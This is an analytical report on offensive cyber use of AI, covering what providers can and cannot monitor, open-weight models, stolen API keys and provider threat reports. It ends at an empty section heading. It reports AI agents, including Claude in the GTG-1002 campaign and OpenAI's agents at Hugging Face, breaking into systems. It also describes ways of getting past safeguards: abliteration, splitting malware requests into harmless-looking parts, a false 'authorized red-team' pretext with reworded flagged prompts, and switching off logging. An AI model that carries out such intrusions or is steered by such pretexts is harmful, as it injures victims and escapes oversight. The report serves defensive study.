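# Offensive cyber use that AI providers cannot see: open-weight models, criminal chatbots and actors who switch providers

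## What an AI provider can and cannot see

Offensive cyber use of AI means using an AI model to help break into computers, steal from them, damage them or deceive the people who use them. Most of these models are large language models, programs that read and write text, including working computer code. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists what attackers can do with them: write phishing messages tailored to a particular victim, write and debug malware, search software for flaws to exploit, and rework malicious code until detectors no longer recognise it. Newer models can also act as agents, which run commands, read the results and choose their next step, sometimes for hours, with little human help.

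Much of the public evidence on offensive cyber use of AI comes from the companies that run the models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They search their own services' records, close the accounts of people they believe are criminals or spies, and publish some of what they find. A company's records don't show what someone does with another company's model, and if someone runs a model on their own machine, no company has a record of the prompts.

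### Weights and who holds them

A language model consists mostly of weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts and that together determine how the model replies to a given text. Anyone who has the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model, and everyone else has to send their requests to someone who runs it.

With a hosted model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers. Users reach the model through a chat page or an API, which lets one program send requests to another, usually with a secret key that identifies the paying customer. Anthropic's Claude models work this way, and many writers call such models "closed". An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download, run and modify. Zhipu AI (a Chinese company called Z.ai abroad) makes the open-weight GLM models, and DeepSeek's models and Moonshot AI's Kimi models are also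 open-weight. OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind have published some too. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compares a model to a helper and says that some companies control how you deal with the helper, while others let you take it home and do what you want with it.

Requests to a hosted model pass through machines that the provider runs, so the provider can see which account sent each one. A misuse classifier, an automated system that screens for harmful requests, can flag or block a prompt before the model answers, and a similar check can run on the answer. The provider can also store the exchange. When the model works as an agent, the stored text includes its tool calls (the commands it issues to a computer) and their results, which may let an investigator follow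 a break-in step by step. These records of accounts, prompts, outputs, tool calls and flags make up the provider's telemetry.

Storing transcripts matters because providers often recognize incidents late and can hold the evidence for months without knowing it. In 2026 Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for cases in which Claude had reached the real internet, and it reported three incidents. It then discovered that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from more than half a year earlier. These were the company's own tests, with no customer trying to hide anything.

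A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, repair safeguards as people find holes in them, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a government test report from July 2026. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all depend on control over access. Publication ends that control permanently, because people can copy the file, pass it on and run it on private systems. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, remains in the published weights, but anyone who has them can often reverse it easily. Techniques meant to prevent this have not held up well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reports that they were undone within minutes using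 a few dozen training examples. A developer can later stop offering the download, which slows the spread but leaves existing copies in circulation.

People can also download "uncensored" models, which someone else has already altered so that they seldom refuse. One way to make them is abliteration, which changes the model's weights. CBS News found more than 8,000 entries under the search term "abliterated" on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models. For this reason, when CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested how well Zhipu's GLM-5.2 resists jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse), it cautioned that users who host the model themselves can get around the safeguards whatever the score.

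The controls on Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, were short-lived. According to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen, Zhipu held back the model's weights for about two weeks in August 2026 to finish security assessments, and planned to keep the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. Verification only works on people who use Zhipu's own service. After the release, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, a competitor with a commercial interest in the comparison, but their finding agrees with what both government institutes say about open weights in general.

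Privacy is not suspicious in itself. The UK institute lists the ability to run a model without sending any data back to the developer as one of the benefits of open-weight models for organisations. A hospital and a criminal running the same model both get this privacy.

### Six routes to a model

An attacker can reach a model in at least six ways, and each leaves different records with different people.

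| Route | What the model's developer sees | What the host or go-between sees | What only the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account with the provider | Account, prompts, outputs, tool calls, classifier flags | Usually the same company | The person behind a false name; any work done without the model |
| Wrapper sold by someone else | Hosted model underneath: prompts, under the seller's account. Open-weight model underneath: nothing | The seller sees buyers' payments and can read their prompts | What the buyer does with the answers |
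| Stolen key | Requests under the victim's name, or less if a cloud company runs the model | The cloud company sees requests and charges; the victim sees the bill, and prompts if logging is on | Who is really typing |
| Third-party host of an open-weight model | Nothing | Account and payment; prompts and outputs if the host keeps them | Whatever happens away from the host |
| Hijacked server | Nothing | The owner sees extra load and any logs; the owner's cloud company sees network traffic | Usually the prompts and their purpose |
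| Own hardware | Nothing after the download | There is no host | Everything up to the attack itself |

A provider gets its best view of an attacker from the attacker's account on its service, but even there it sees only the requests and seldom learns how the answers were used. Intent is also hard to judge from a prompt, because a defender analyzing malware and a criminal improving it may ask for much the same help. CBS News reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face turned to open-weight models for part of its investigation because the safeguards on Claude models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

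A wrapper is a product that passes its users' requests to someone else's model, usually with added instructions. If that model is hosted, the buyers pay the seller, and the seller holds the account with the model's provider. The provider receives the text of every request but sees one customer where there may be hundreds. How much a provider can see of a "criminal chatbot" therefore depends on how the seller runs it. A chatbot sold for crime, under a name such as WormGPT, may be a wrapper around a well-known hosted model, in which case that model's provider has a record of the requests and can cut off access. The seller may instead run an open-weight model on their own server, in which case the model's developer has no record of the requests and no way to cut off access.

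When an attacker uses a stolen API key, the activity appears under the name of the customer who owns it. The security company Sysdig named this practice LLMjacking, and the term now covers the use of exposed servers as well as stolen credentials. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) put the possible cost to a victim at more than $100,000 a day and reported that some thieves resell access to people who have been banned by providers or live in sanctioned countries. This makes ban counts harder to interpret, because a banned user may soon return through another customer's account.

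Red Sky Alliance described a 2026 case in which an intruder found a leaked key with administrator rights to a company's Amazon cloud account. The intruder created a new user, subscribed to one or more AI models and ran them at the company's expense. Bedrock, the Amazon service involved, runs models from several developers on Amazon's machines, so a model's developer may learn less about such a request than it would on its own service. The victim may also learn little. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, attackers on Bedrock check whether the account logs its model requests and, if it does, try to switch the logging off. The same organisation notes that thieves resell hijacked access through unfiltered chatbots. A buyer's prompt may then pass through the chatbot and a stolen account before it reaches the model, so the request is recorded under the account owner's name rather than the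 buyer's or seller's.

When a third party hosts an open-weight model, the developer cannot see how it is used, but the host can. *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026) points out that an open-weight model can run locally or in the cloud with an inference provider, a business that runs models for paying customers. Such a business could log requests, run classifiers and ban people, much as the provider of a hosted model could, but it decides whether to do so. The UK institute's tests are a harmless example of use that developers cannot see. Its staff had GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro carry out long simulated attacks on corporate networks without using the developers' own services, so Zhipu and DeepSeek would have no record of those runs in their logs.

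A hijacked server is harder to investigate because the company or hobbyist who owns it is not monitoring its use. Many people install an open-weight model on an internet-facing machine and leave it open to anyone who finds the address. The owner may keep no log of prompts and may notice only that the machine has slowed down.

The remaining case is an attacker who runs a model on their own hardware. De Gregorio argues that tracing an attack to a particular open-weight model is hard because the operator can disable watermarks (hidden marks in a model's output) and keeps the activity unrecorded. The attack still leaves traces with its target, and investigators sometimes recover an attacker's files. But this evidence emerges through a mistake, a seizure or a careful victim, and AI companies cannot find it by searching harder.

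### What it takes to run a model privately

How many attackers can run a model privately depends heavily on how much memory it needs. To answer at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the fast memory of graphics processors (GPUs). Multiplying the number of parameters by the space each one takes up gives a rough estimate of the memory required. Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores most of them in a compressed four-bit format, at half a byte each, which gives about 1.4 terabytes. With overhead, the actual file is 1.56 terabytes, according to the cloud company Lambda, which spreads it over 16 GPUs.

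Kimi K3's design saves a lot of computation but little memory. The model is a mixture of experts, with 896 sub-networks, and it sends each token (a word or piece of a word) through only 16 of them, plus some shared parts. NVIDIA (2026) puts the share in use at any moment at 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total. All the sub-networks still have to be ready in memory, because the next token may need a different 16. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), the instructions for running the model on widely used server software, gives a minimum of 1,680 gigabytes of GPU memory. A server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 processors has 1,128 gigabytes, so running the model takes two such servers or one set of eight newer GB300s.

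A top gaming card, the RTX 5090, has 32 gigabytes of memory, so matching vLLM's minimum would take more than fifty of them, and they would also have to be connected. But the weights of a model with 32 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes in a four-bit format and fit easily on one card. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that a single card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the best of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because the estimate is based on general benchmarks and Epoch AI warns that small models are more likely to be tuned to those. Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecasts that one such card will run something as capable as GLM-5.2 in roughly 18 months.

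Attackers can rent servers to run a model themselves. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, Sayem Ahmed estimates that GLM-5.3 needs about eight H200 chips, which rent for about $30 an hour in total. At 100 tokens a second, generating 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. The UK institute estimated that a 100-million-token simulated attack with the slightly older GLM-5.2 would cost about $46 at the prices Zhipu advertises for its own shared service. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Ahmed assumes a server that does one job at a time and counts only generated text, while the institute also counts the tokens the model reads. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that criminals who want to save money will prefer a shared service, where a company handles the prompts, unless they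 would pay a lot for secrecy.

Renting a whole machine falls between the two. Google Cloud, for example, publishes instructions for running Kimi K3 on machines that customers rent from it. A company that rents out machines knows the customer, the payment and the hours of use, and can see network traffic, but it does not ordinarily read what the customer types into software on the machine. Running an open-weight model on rented servers therefore leaves records that police with a name and a date could ask for, but a search of those records for malicious prompts would find nothing.

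### Availability, adoption and harm

Capability diffusion, the spread of an ability to more actors, has three stages that are easy to confuse. Availability means that people could get the ability. Adoption means that attackers use it. Harm means that their use causes more damage than would otherwise have happened.

The work of Fasano and colleagues on GLM-5.3 establishes that a model with strong offensive skills is available outside its developer's control and that its safeguards are easy to bypass, but not that any criminal has used it. The thousands of abliterated models on Hugging Face are also evidence only of availability, and Ahmed notes that people make them mainly for simulated attacks in security testing. Proving adoption requires traces of real attackers using the models. Proving harm requires further evidence, because a gang may use a model every day to write emails that it would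 have written anyway.

Provider telemetry is most directly evidence of adoption, and only of adoption of that provider's models. If a provider searches a year of its records for a serious kind of attack, such as an agent breaking into a network on its own, and finds no cases or only three, that count does not establish how common such attacks are in the world.

If a provider finds little offensive cyber use in its records, hardly anyone may be doing it, the people doing it may be using other models, or the provider may have failed to recognise it. Two quantities separate these explanations. Coverage is the share of malicious operations that involve the provider's service at all, and the detection rate is the share of those operations that the provider recognises as malicious. A provider can learn something about its detection rate by staging attacks on its own service and counting how many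 its systems catch. To measure coverage, it would need to know how many operations went elsewhere, which it cannot get from its own records.

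## Provider reports on banned accounts

AI companies' threat reports describe people who misused their models and how the companies responded. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each released several in 2026, ranging from descriptions of a single campaign to statistics on hundreds of users. How far a report's findings generalize depends on how the company found its cases and which ones it chose to publish.

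### From a flag to a published case

A case can begin with an automated flag or a lead that an analyst follows up. Google runs classifiers on its Gemini models, and Anthropic combines automated safeguards with a threat intelligence team. A single suspicious request seldom shows whether a user is malicious. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) places a meaningful share of threat activity in a "gray zone" of requests to translate a text, modify some code or create a website, which could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns across many exchanges, such as accounts that work together, the language their users write in and the hours when they are active.

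Outside evidence greatly helps providers identify attackers. Two of the three cyber cases in that report overlapped with research that security companies had published, and in one of them somebody had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that was reportedly also used to send phishing messages. In the third, OpenAI saw the users post evidence of their work in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. It is unclear from the overlap whether outside research led OpenAI to the accounts or only confirmed its suspicions. Either way, providers will more easily recognize attackers whom somebody already tracks than those nobody has noticed.

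The company then closes the accounts and often passes technical details to the authorities or other companies, but this may not stop the activity for long. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a case, disclosed by Anthropic, in which a reseller gave dozens of life-science researchers access to Claude in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The reseller hid the content of their requests by using a channel on which the provider keeps no data. After the ban, the reseller returned within days under new identities. The case concerned biology, but a reseller serving hackers could do the same.

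Finally, providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that these cases are the most notable and novel it has identified, not typical misuse. According to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, the actors include affiliates of the ShinyHunters crime group and suspected Russian spies who went after Ukrainian government, military and diplomatic targets. The suspected spies used AI to build a system that detected when security software flagged their malware and rewrote the code until it got through.

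Anthropic concluded from such cases that attackers increasingly have AI carry out large parts of an operation while humans supervise. That may well be true, but cases picked for novelty would look more advanced every year even if ordinary misuse stayed the same, because methods that were new last year would no longer be picked. The only case in the report that involved Claude Fable or Mythos-class models was one of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's outputs. Stronger safeguards or tighter access might explain why there were no others, but so might the choice of cases.

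### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), by three Anthropic staff members, analyzes a larger and less hand-picked set of 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Anthropic summarized what each user had done. The team then identified the attack methods in the summaries and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog that security analysts use as a common vocabulary. ATT&CK groups techniques by tactic, meaning what the attacker wants to achieve at that point, such as getting in, avoiding detection or stealing data.

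This produced 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques. An observation is a technique that appeared in an account's summary, so the figure doesn't count attacks or victims. The mean is about 17 observations per account, and the median is 16.

The 832 accounts are also only some of those that Anthropic investigated and banned over the year. The team chose them because it had enough detail about their activity to map it. That probably favors busy users over those banned after a request or two, who would leave little to map. Because the study covers only some of the accounts that one company caught, it can't show what share of Claude users are attackers, or what share of the world's attackers use Claude.

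Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, threat intelligence about the user, efforts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | The model's capacity to help with the requested harm; access through the API or an agentic coding tool |
| Impact | 0–30 | Scores from safety classifiers; investigators' view of actual or potential consequences |

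Claude grades the technical skill from the user's prompts and tool use. Security analysts traditionally multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, because multiplication would give a zero to an attacker who has built working malware but has no known victim, and a provider wants to catch that person early. The resulting score ranks how much a case should worry Anthropic, but they acknowledge that adding the factors means it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

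The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues see this as a sign that AI is helping attackers run more sophisticated operations more easily, though they acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise.

Changes in detection could in principle explain the entire rise in the higher-risk share. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk accounts misuse Claude in each half-year, and that Anthropic catches and documents a tenth of each group in the first half. Its sample then holds 100 low-risk and 50 higher-risk accounts, so 33% are higher-risk. If in the second half it still catches a tenth of the low-risk accounts but a quarter of the higher-risk ones, the sample holds 100 and 125, and the higher-risk share rises to 56% even though users' behavior hasn't changed. Anthropic would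 have had to become two and a half times better at finding higher-risk users without improving at finding the rest, which seems unlikely, but a smaller improvement could still explain part of the rise.

Guru and colleagues also point to changes in what users asked for. Between the two halves, searches for user accounts on a compromised system rose by 8.9% and automated theft of data by 6.2%, while the development of malware and other tools fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. Users may be moving from preparing attacks to carrying them out, or the company may have got better at spotting people who carry them out. A real change seems likely, given how much better models became at agentic work over that year, but the study doesn't show how large it was. The study also doesn't establish one of its key findings, that the number of attackers is growing, because a share can rise while the number falls.

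### Making malware and moving through networks

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare for attacks. Among all the accounts, 574 (69%) developed capabilities, which nearly always meant writing malware. About 65% disguised files or code so that security software would not recognize them, and about 55% worked on disabling or bypassing a victim's defenses. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement, in which an intruder spreads from one compromised machine to others on the same network. Fewer than 12 used it to operate remote services, the ordinary tools for logging in to other machines. Attacks on cloud systems and on the software that manages user accounts in large organizations were also rarer than their role in real break-ins would suggest.

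The data don't show why the figure falls from 69% to 6.5%. Attackers may do the later part by hand or with another company's model. Claude may refuse more often at that stage. Anthropic may also miss more of this activity, because a person who uses Claude Code to log in to one server after another looks much like a systems administrator, whereas a request for software that steals passwords has few innocent explanations. The figure does show that at least 54 accounts had reached the stage of spreading through networks with Claude's help.

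Those 54 accounts scored 56.4 on average, against 46.8 for the whole set, and no other technique distinguished high-risk accounts as clearly. Part of this link may be built into the score, since an investigator would naturally give more impact points to someone working inside a victim's network. Technical skill was a weak guide to risk. After Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score, its correlation with the rest of the score was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The number of techniques an account used was a similarly weak guide, with a correlation of 0.27. Unskilled users with many techniques available are no longer unusual, so security teams that judge an attacker by skill or number of techniques may misjudge how much AI is helping.

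### GTG-1002

The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 shows what those measures miss. The attacker, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries, and the study gives it the maximum score of 100. Yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk accounts.

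The operation stood out because Claude could use hacking tools as an agent, without waiting for a person at each step. The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's agentic programming tool, on a machine with Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with software for testing security. They connected open-source hacking tools to Claude Code through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of letting a model operate other programs.

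According to Guru and colleagues, Claude first mapped dozens of services that the targets had exposed to the internet. It then exploited a flaw in a public web server to pass commands to the victim's internal cloud network. There it collected private keys and access tokens, which it used to get into other parts of the network. It adapted when it encountered unfamiliar systems. It also gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records for removal. Humans set the overall direction and ordered the final download.

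This case proves that this was possible against real targets by late 2025. It is a bad basis for estimating how common it was, because it is a single case and Anthropic considers the actor the most dangerous it had observed. The provider could see that a model had chosen the logins and file transfers, whereas a victim's logs might record only the actions themselves. ATT&CK would not capture this either, since it has no entry for an AI agent that links the stages of an attack by itself. Guru and colleagues say Anthropic is talking to MITRE about adding such behavior.

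### OpenAI and the missing novelty

OpenAI reached a calmer conclusion in October 2025. In the cyber cases, it found no evidence of new tactics, or that its models had given attackers novel offensive capabilities. The models consistently refused openly malicious requests. OpenAI had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since it began its public threat reports in February 2024. That total isn't comparable to Anthropic's 832, because it counts networks of accounts and includes scams and covert political influence as well as hacking.

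OpenAI's Russian-language case shows the limits of such a refusal. The user wanted malware that takes remote control of a computer and steals passwords. When ChatGPT refused direct requests, the user asked for components: code that converts a program into a form that runs directly in memory, code that reads passwords saved in a browser, and code that sends files to a Telegram bot. Each has legitimate uses. OpenAI believes the user then probably assembled them into working malware elsewhere, but it could not verify what happened off its platform.

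A second cluster of accounts, whose users wrote in Korean, overlapped with a campaign against South Korean diplomatic missions that the security company Trellix had described. Each account seemed to be used for a single task, such as setting up a private network or adapting a browser extension. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had produced the malicious programs in Trellix's report, though the people behind those programs may have used ChatGPT while preparing other parts of the operation. A third cluster, whose users wrote in Chinese, overlapped with groups that target Taiwan's semiconductor industry. These users asked for polite phishing emails in several languages and for help debugging their tools, and some of their code resembled malware that security companies had already found. They knew a good deal about encryption but protected their traffic with a simple, unchanging key.

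OpenAI's finding of "no novel capability" is narrow because it only compares what its models supplied with what public sources already offer. By that test, a criminal who builds a password stealer in an afternoon instead of a month has gained nothing novel, and neither has a spy who can now write convincing Japanese. OpenAI concluded that the Chinese-language group mainly wanted to do its existing work more efficiently. The "no novel capability" finding is also based only on the conversations, while the harm would come from what the attackers built with the answers.

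The finding is also old now. OpenAI's later reports are mostly about scams and political influence, so they don't update it, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents in July 2026 suggests that its newer models could do far more for an attacker than those of 2025. The later reports do show how little a provider may know about what happens after a conversation. OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a romance scam run from Cambodia that seemed to be handling hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day. Both figures came mainly from what the scammers had typed into ChatGPT, which OpenAI could not check.

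The same report covers a user with links to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user later returned with status reports to edit, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. If the user had not come back, the case would have looked like a successful refusal in OpenAI's records.

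The operators of a Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create the campaign's content. It learned of the campaign mostly through the reports, which the operators had reason to exaggerate. Motives can also be unclear. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI says it cannot determine why Chinese operators chose an American model over a Chinese one.

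In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them. The estimate depends on how well OpenAI recognizes scammers, and every scam it misses inflates the ratio. A scammer who asks for a polite translation is harder to recognize than someone who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is a scam.

### Google's wider net

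Google is in a different position because it also owns Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for the organizations that suffer them. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) drew on Mandiant's investigations, Google's own research and Gemini. Investigators who start from a victim's network can find an attack whichever model the attacker used, even if no provider flagged it.

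The November 2026 edition contains an example, which NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes* describes in detail. Google found a system called exploit_agent on an exposed test server. The system connects to several language models, some hosted and some local. It watches for security updates to popular web applications, compares the code before and after each update to identify the repaired flaw, writes an attack on that flaw, and launches it against sites that have not yet updated. The same server held data stolen from victims. According to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Google had never before seen attackers fully automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws. Google found the system because the operator left the server exposed, and might still not know about the operator if the server had been secured.

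Most of the other numbers in NTN24's account measure attacks and losses rather than misuse of Gemini. Disclosures of software flaws and the programs that exploit them nearly doubled between January and August 2026. Zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, rose from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, then to 22 in August. In several LLMjacking cases that Mandiant handled, the victim's bill passed $100,000 in a day, and in the worst cases it reached $1 million before anyone stopped the abuse.

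These figures cover activity that a single provider's logs would miss, but it is hard to tell from them how much AI contributed. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, which would increase disclosures, and a single month with 22 zero-days could be chance. The LLMjacking losses are more clearly tied to AI because the thieves steal access to AI models, though the bills don't show what they used the models for.

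Google's account of attackers' methods agrees with OpenAI's from a year earlier, though its tone is more alarmed. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers still mostly target known, unfixed flaws, but much faster and on a larger scale. Attacks can therefore become much more damaging without the kind of novelty OpenAI was looking for.

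The FBI has confirmed part of this picture. ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) reports that an FBI alert on November 13, 2026 warned that criminals had used ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated break-ins, since at least August. Google saw attackers use or test several similar tools. According to the article, these tools are fast but leave recognizable traces in network traffic. Mandiant's caseload is limited to organizations that call it in, and it is also biased toward noisy attackers because investigators find them more often than quiet ones.

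Google introduced a security product alongside the November report, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Anthropic and OpenAI also have an interest in looking vigilant and in presenting misuse of their models as under control. These interests are a reason to be careful with the companies' summaries, but a weaker reason to doubt a case that an outside company or agency has found independently.

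### What the providers hope to gain

The providers still make a good argument for publishing. Anthropic believes it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services. Publishing also has practical benefits, because a provider can see malware while someone is still writing it, before there is a victim to report it, and can see failed attempts, which leave little trace elsewhere. Google also describes finding a zero-day exploit that it believes an attacker developed with AI and planned to use widely, and thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack.

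Anthropic also uses its investigations to change its products. After the study of 832 accounts, it adjusted its classifiers to look for the behavior that marked the riskiest users, and it is developing signals to detect agents that carry out many steps alone. On its most capable models, it now blocks some requests in real time, including requests to develop ransomware, and it has a verification program for people who do risky work for defensive reasons. These measures can only reduce misuse of Claude, but they would be much harder to design without the records from investigations.

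Published details also let companies connect cases that each had seen only in part. In 2025, OpenAI recognized an influence operation in one of Anthropic's reports as the work of an actor it had disrupted the year before. Until it read the report, OpenAI could not have known that the actor it had banned was also using Claude. OpenAI's June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* had already welcomed such reports from Google and Anthropic, saying that OpenAI is only one part of the world of AI.

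## Actors who use several models or move between providers

An actor may appear in two AI companies' records because they used different models for different parts of one operation, or because they switched models after the first one refused a request or its provider banned them. Other banned actors return to the same provider under new accounts. That provider then holds all the records but may not know they belong to the same actor.

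When an actor splits an operation across several providers, each provider sees only its own part while the operation is under way, and that part may look harmless. One company might see somebody polishing emails, and another somebody compiling a list of addresses. Coverage goes up because more providers have a chance to catch the operation, but each has less evidence, so the detection rate probably goes down. If two providers catch the operation, it can appear in both companies' totals.

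When an actor leaves, the first provider sees the activity stop but cannot tell from this whether the actor has moved or given up. A second provider sees only a new customer with no history, and if the actor has moved to a model on their own hardware, no provider sees the later activity. Returning actors also inflate a provider's ban count, because a person banned four times looks like four people until somebody connects the accounts.

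### What OpenAI saw of other companies' models

The users of the Chinese-language accounts that targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry may have divided their cyber operation between ChatGPT and DeepSeek. They asked ChatGPT for phishing emails and help with their tools, and researched what more they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI describes this work as exploratory. The users seem to have wanted a system that would read web pages, pick out people to target and write each of them an email likely to interest them. The evidence of DeepSeek's role comes from the users' conversations with ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not confirm that they built the system, or which model they used if they did.

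OpenAI wrote only that actors "appeared" to be using several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) went further, reporting that the adversaries OpenAI discovered typically planned with ChatGPT and then used other models to carry out their schemes. OpenAI would be unlikely to notice the reverse, in which somebody plans with another company's model and brings ChatGPT a short, ordinary-looking task.

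Influence operations are easier to follow across AI companies than hacking operations because their output is public. "Stop News", a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed in 2024, returned in 2025 and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for another company's video generator. OpenAI found finished videos on YouTube and TikTok but could not tell which model had made them. The operation was recognizable partly because its websites posed as the same news outlets as before, a kind of public clue that hackers seldom leave.

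In "No Bell", OpenAI's name for a pro-Russian operation aimed at Africa, a user asked ChatGPT for image prompts to give to Gemini. Another time, the user gave ChatGPT an image that Gemini appeared to have made and asked for changes. OpenAI then found it at the top of a Facebook page, so the company could trace the image from a competitor's model through ChatGPT to publication.

In February 2026 OpenAI said that threat actors may use different models at various points in their work. It gave the example of the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who claimed in a status report that teams in their province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, both open-weight language models. OpenAI could not verify the claim. Its statement supports the view that threat actors mix models, but OpenAI gave no figure for how often this happens.

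The firmest link between two providers also concerns an influence operation. OpenAI read Anthropic's report and recognized the actor from an earlier operation that it called "A2Z". Axios took the link to suggest that the actor was using both companies' tools. The actor may have used both all along, or may have started using Claude after OpenAI banned them. The order in which the companies caught the actor doesn't settle this, because Anthropic could have taken a long time to notice them. The date of the actor's first request to Claude would help a great deal, because a date before the ban would rule out the ban as the reason they started using Claude.

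### One hacker with Claude and Codex

Investigators who recover an attacker's files can see work that the attacker spread over several providers. OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, from June 2026, describes one such case. An intruder was using a server that belonged to a friend of the researchers to attack others. The friend discovered this and copied the intruder's working directory before cleaning the machine. The intruder had installed Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, on the server, so the directory contained full logs of both agents, including the attacker's prompts, the models' reasoning, the tools they used and any recorded policy violations. The logs covered more than 1,000 sessions, and the recovered material documented break-ins at 14 or more companies.

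Claude Opus 4.5 did most of the work. Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, had a smaller part, which VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* lists as research, reviewing reports and sorting through compromised machines. Claude did the riskier share and hardly ever refused, so the attacker doesn't seem to have divided the work to get around refusals. He told the agents that he was conducting an authorized red-team exercise, in which a company has testers attack its own systems. Claude recorded nine policy violations and Codex one, and each time he reworded the request more mildly and carried on.

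Most of those violations came when he asked how to profit from the stolen data, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026). The models often identified selling stolen data as unlikely to be part of a legitimate test, but he eventually got a list of suggestions. The logs don't show whether he made any money.

Automated checks at both companies had thus flagged individual requests but had not ended the attacker's access. A log on the attacker's server can't show whether an analyst at either company ever looked at the account. Anthropic's records may also have pointed to the wrong person. The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer who used it for website design and similar projects. Somebody broke into the developer's server on February 2, 2026, and two weeks later copied everything on it to a machine the attacker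 controlled. The copy probably kept the developer's login, in which case Anthropic would have seen the developer's account switch from web design to hacking.

The researchers believe the attacker is a young man in Addis Ababa, partly because he had also asked Claude to edit his résumé. Recovered files probably overrepresent people this careless. If providers seldom obstruct attackers, the files are also a poor guide to how attackers respond when obstructed. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that the same hacker could now automate his attacks to the same degree with Qwen 3.6 on a local machine. Nobody has tested this claim on this case, but if Uren is right, the attacker could switch at any time to a model that neither company can monitor. At the time of the attacks he had little reason to switch, because the hosted models were doing what he asked.

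### BOSSAI and the models that refused

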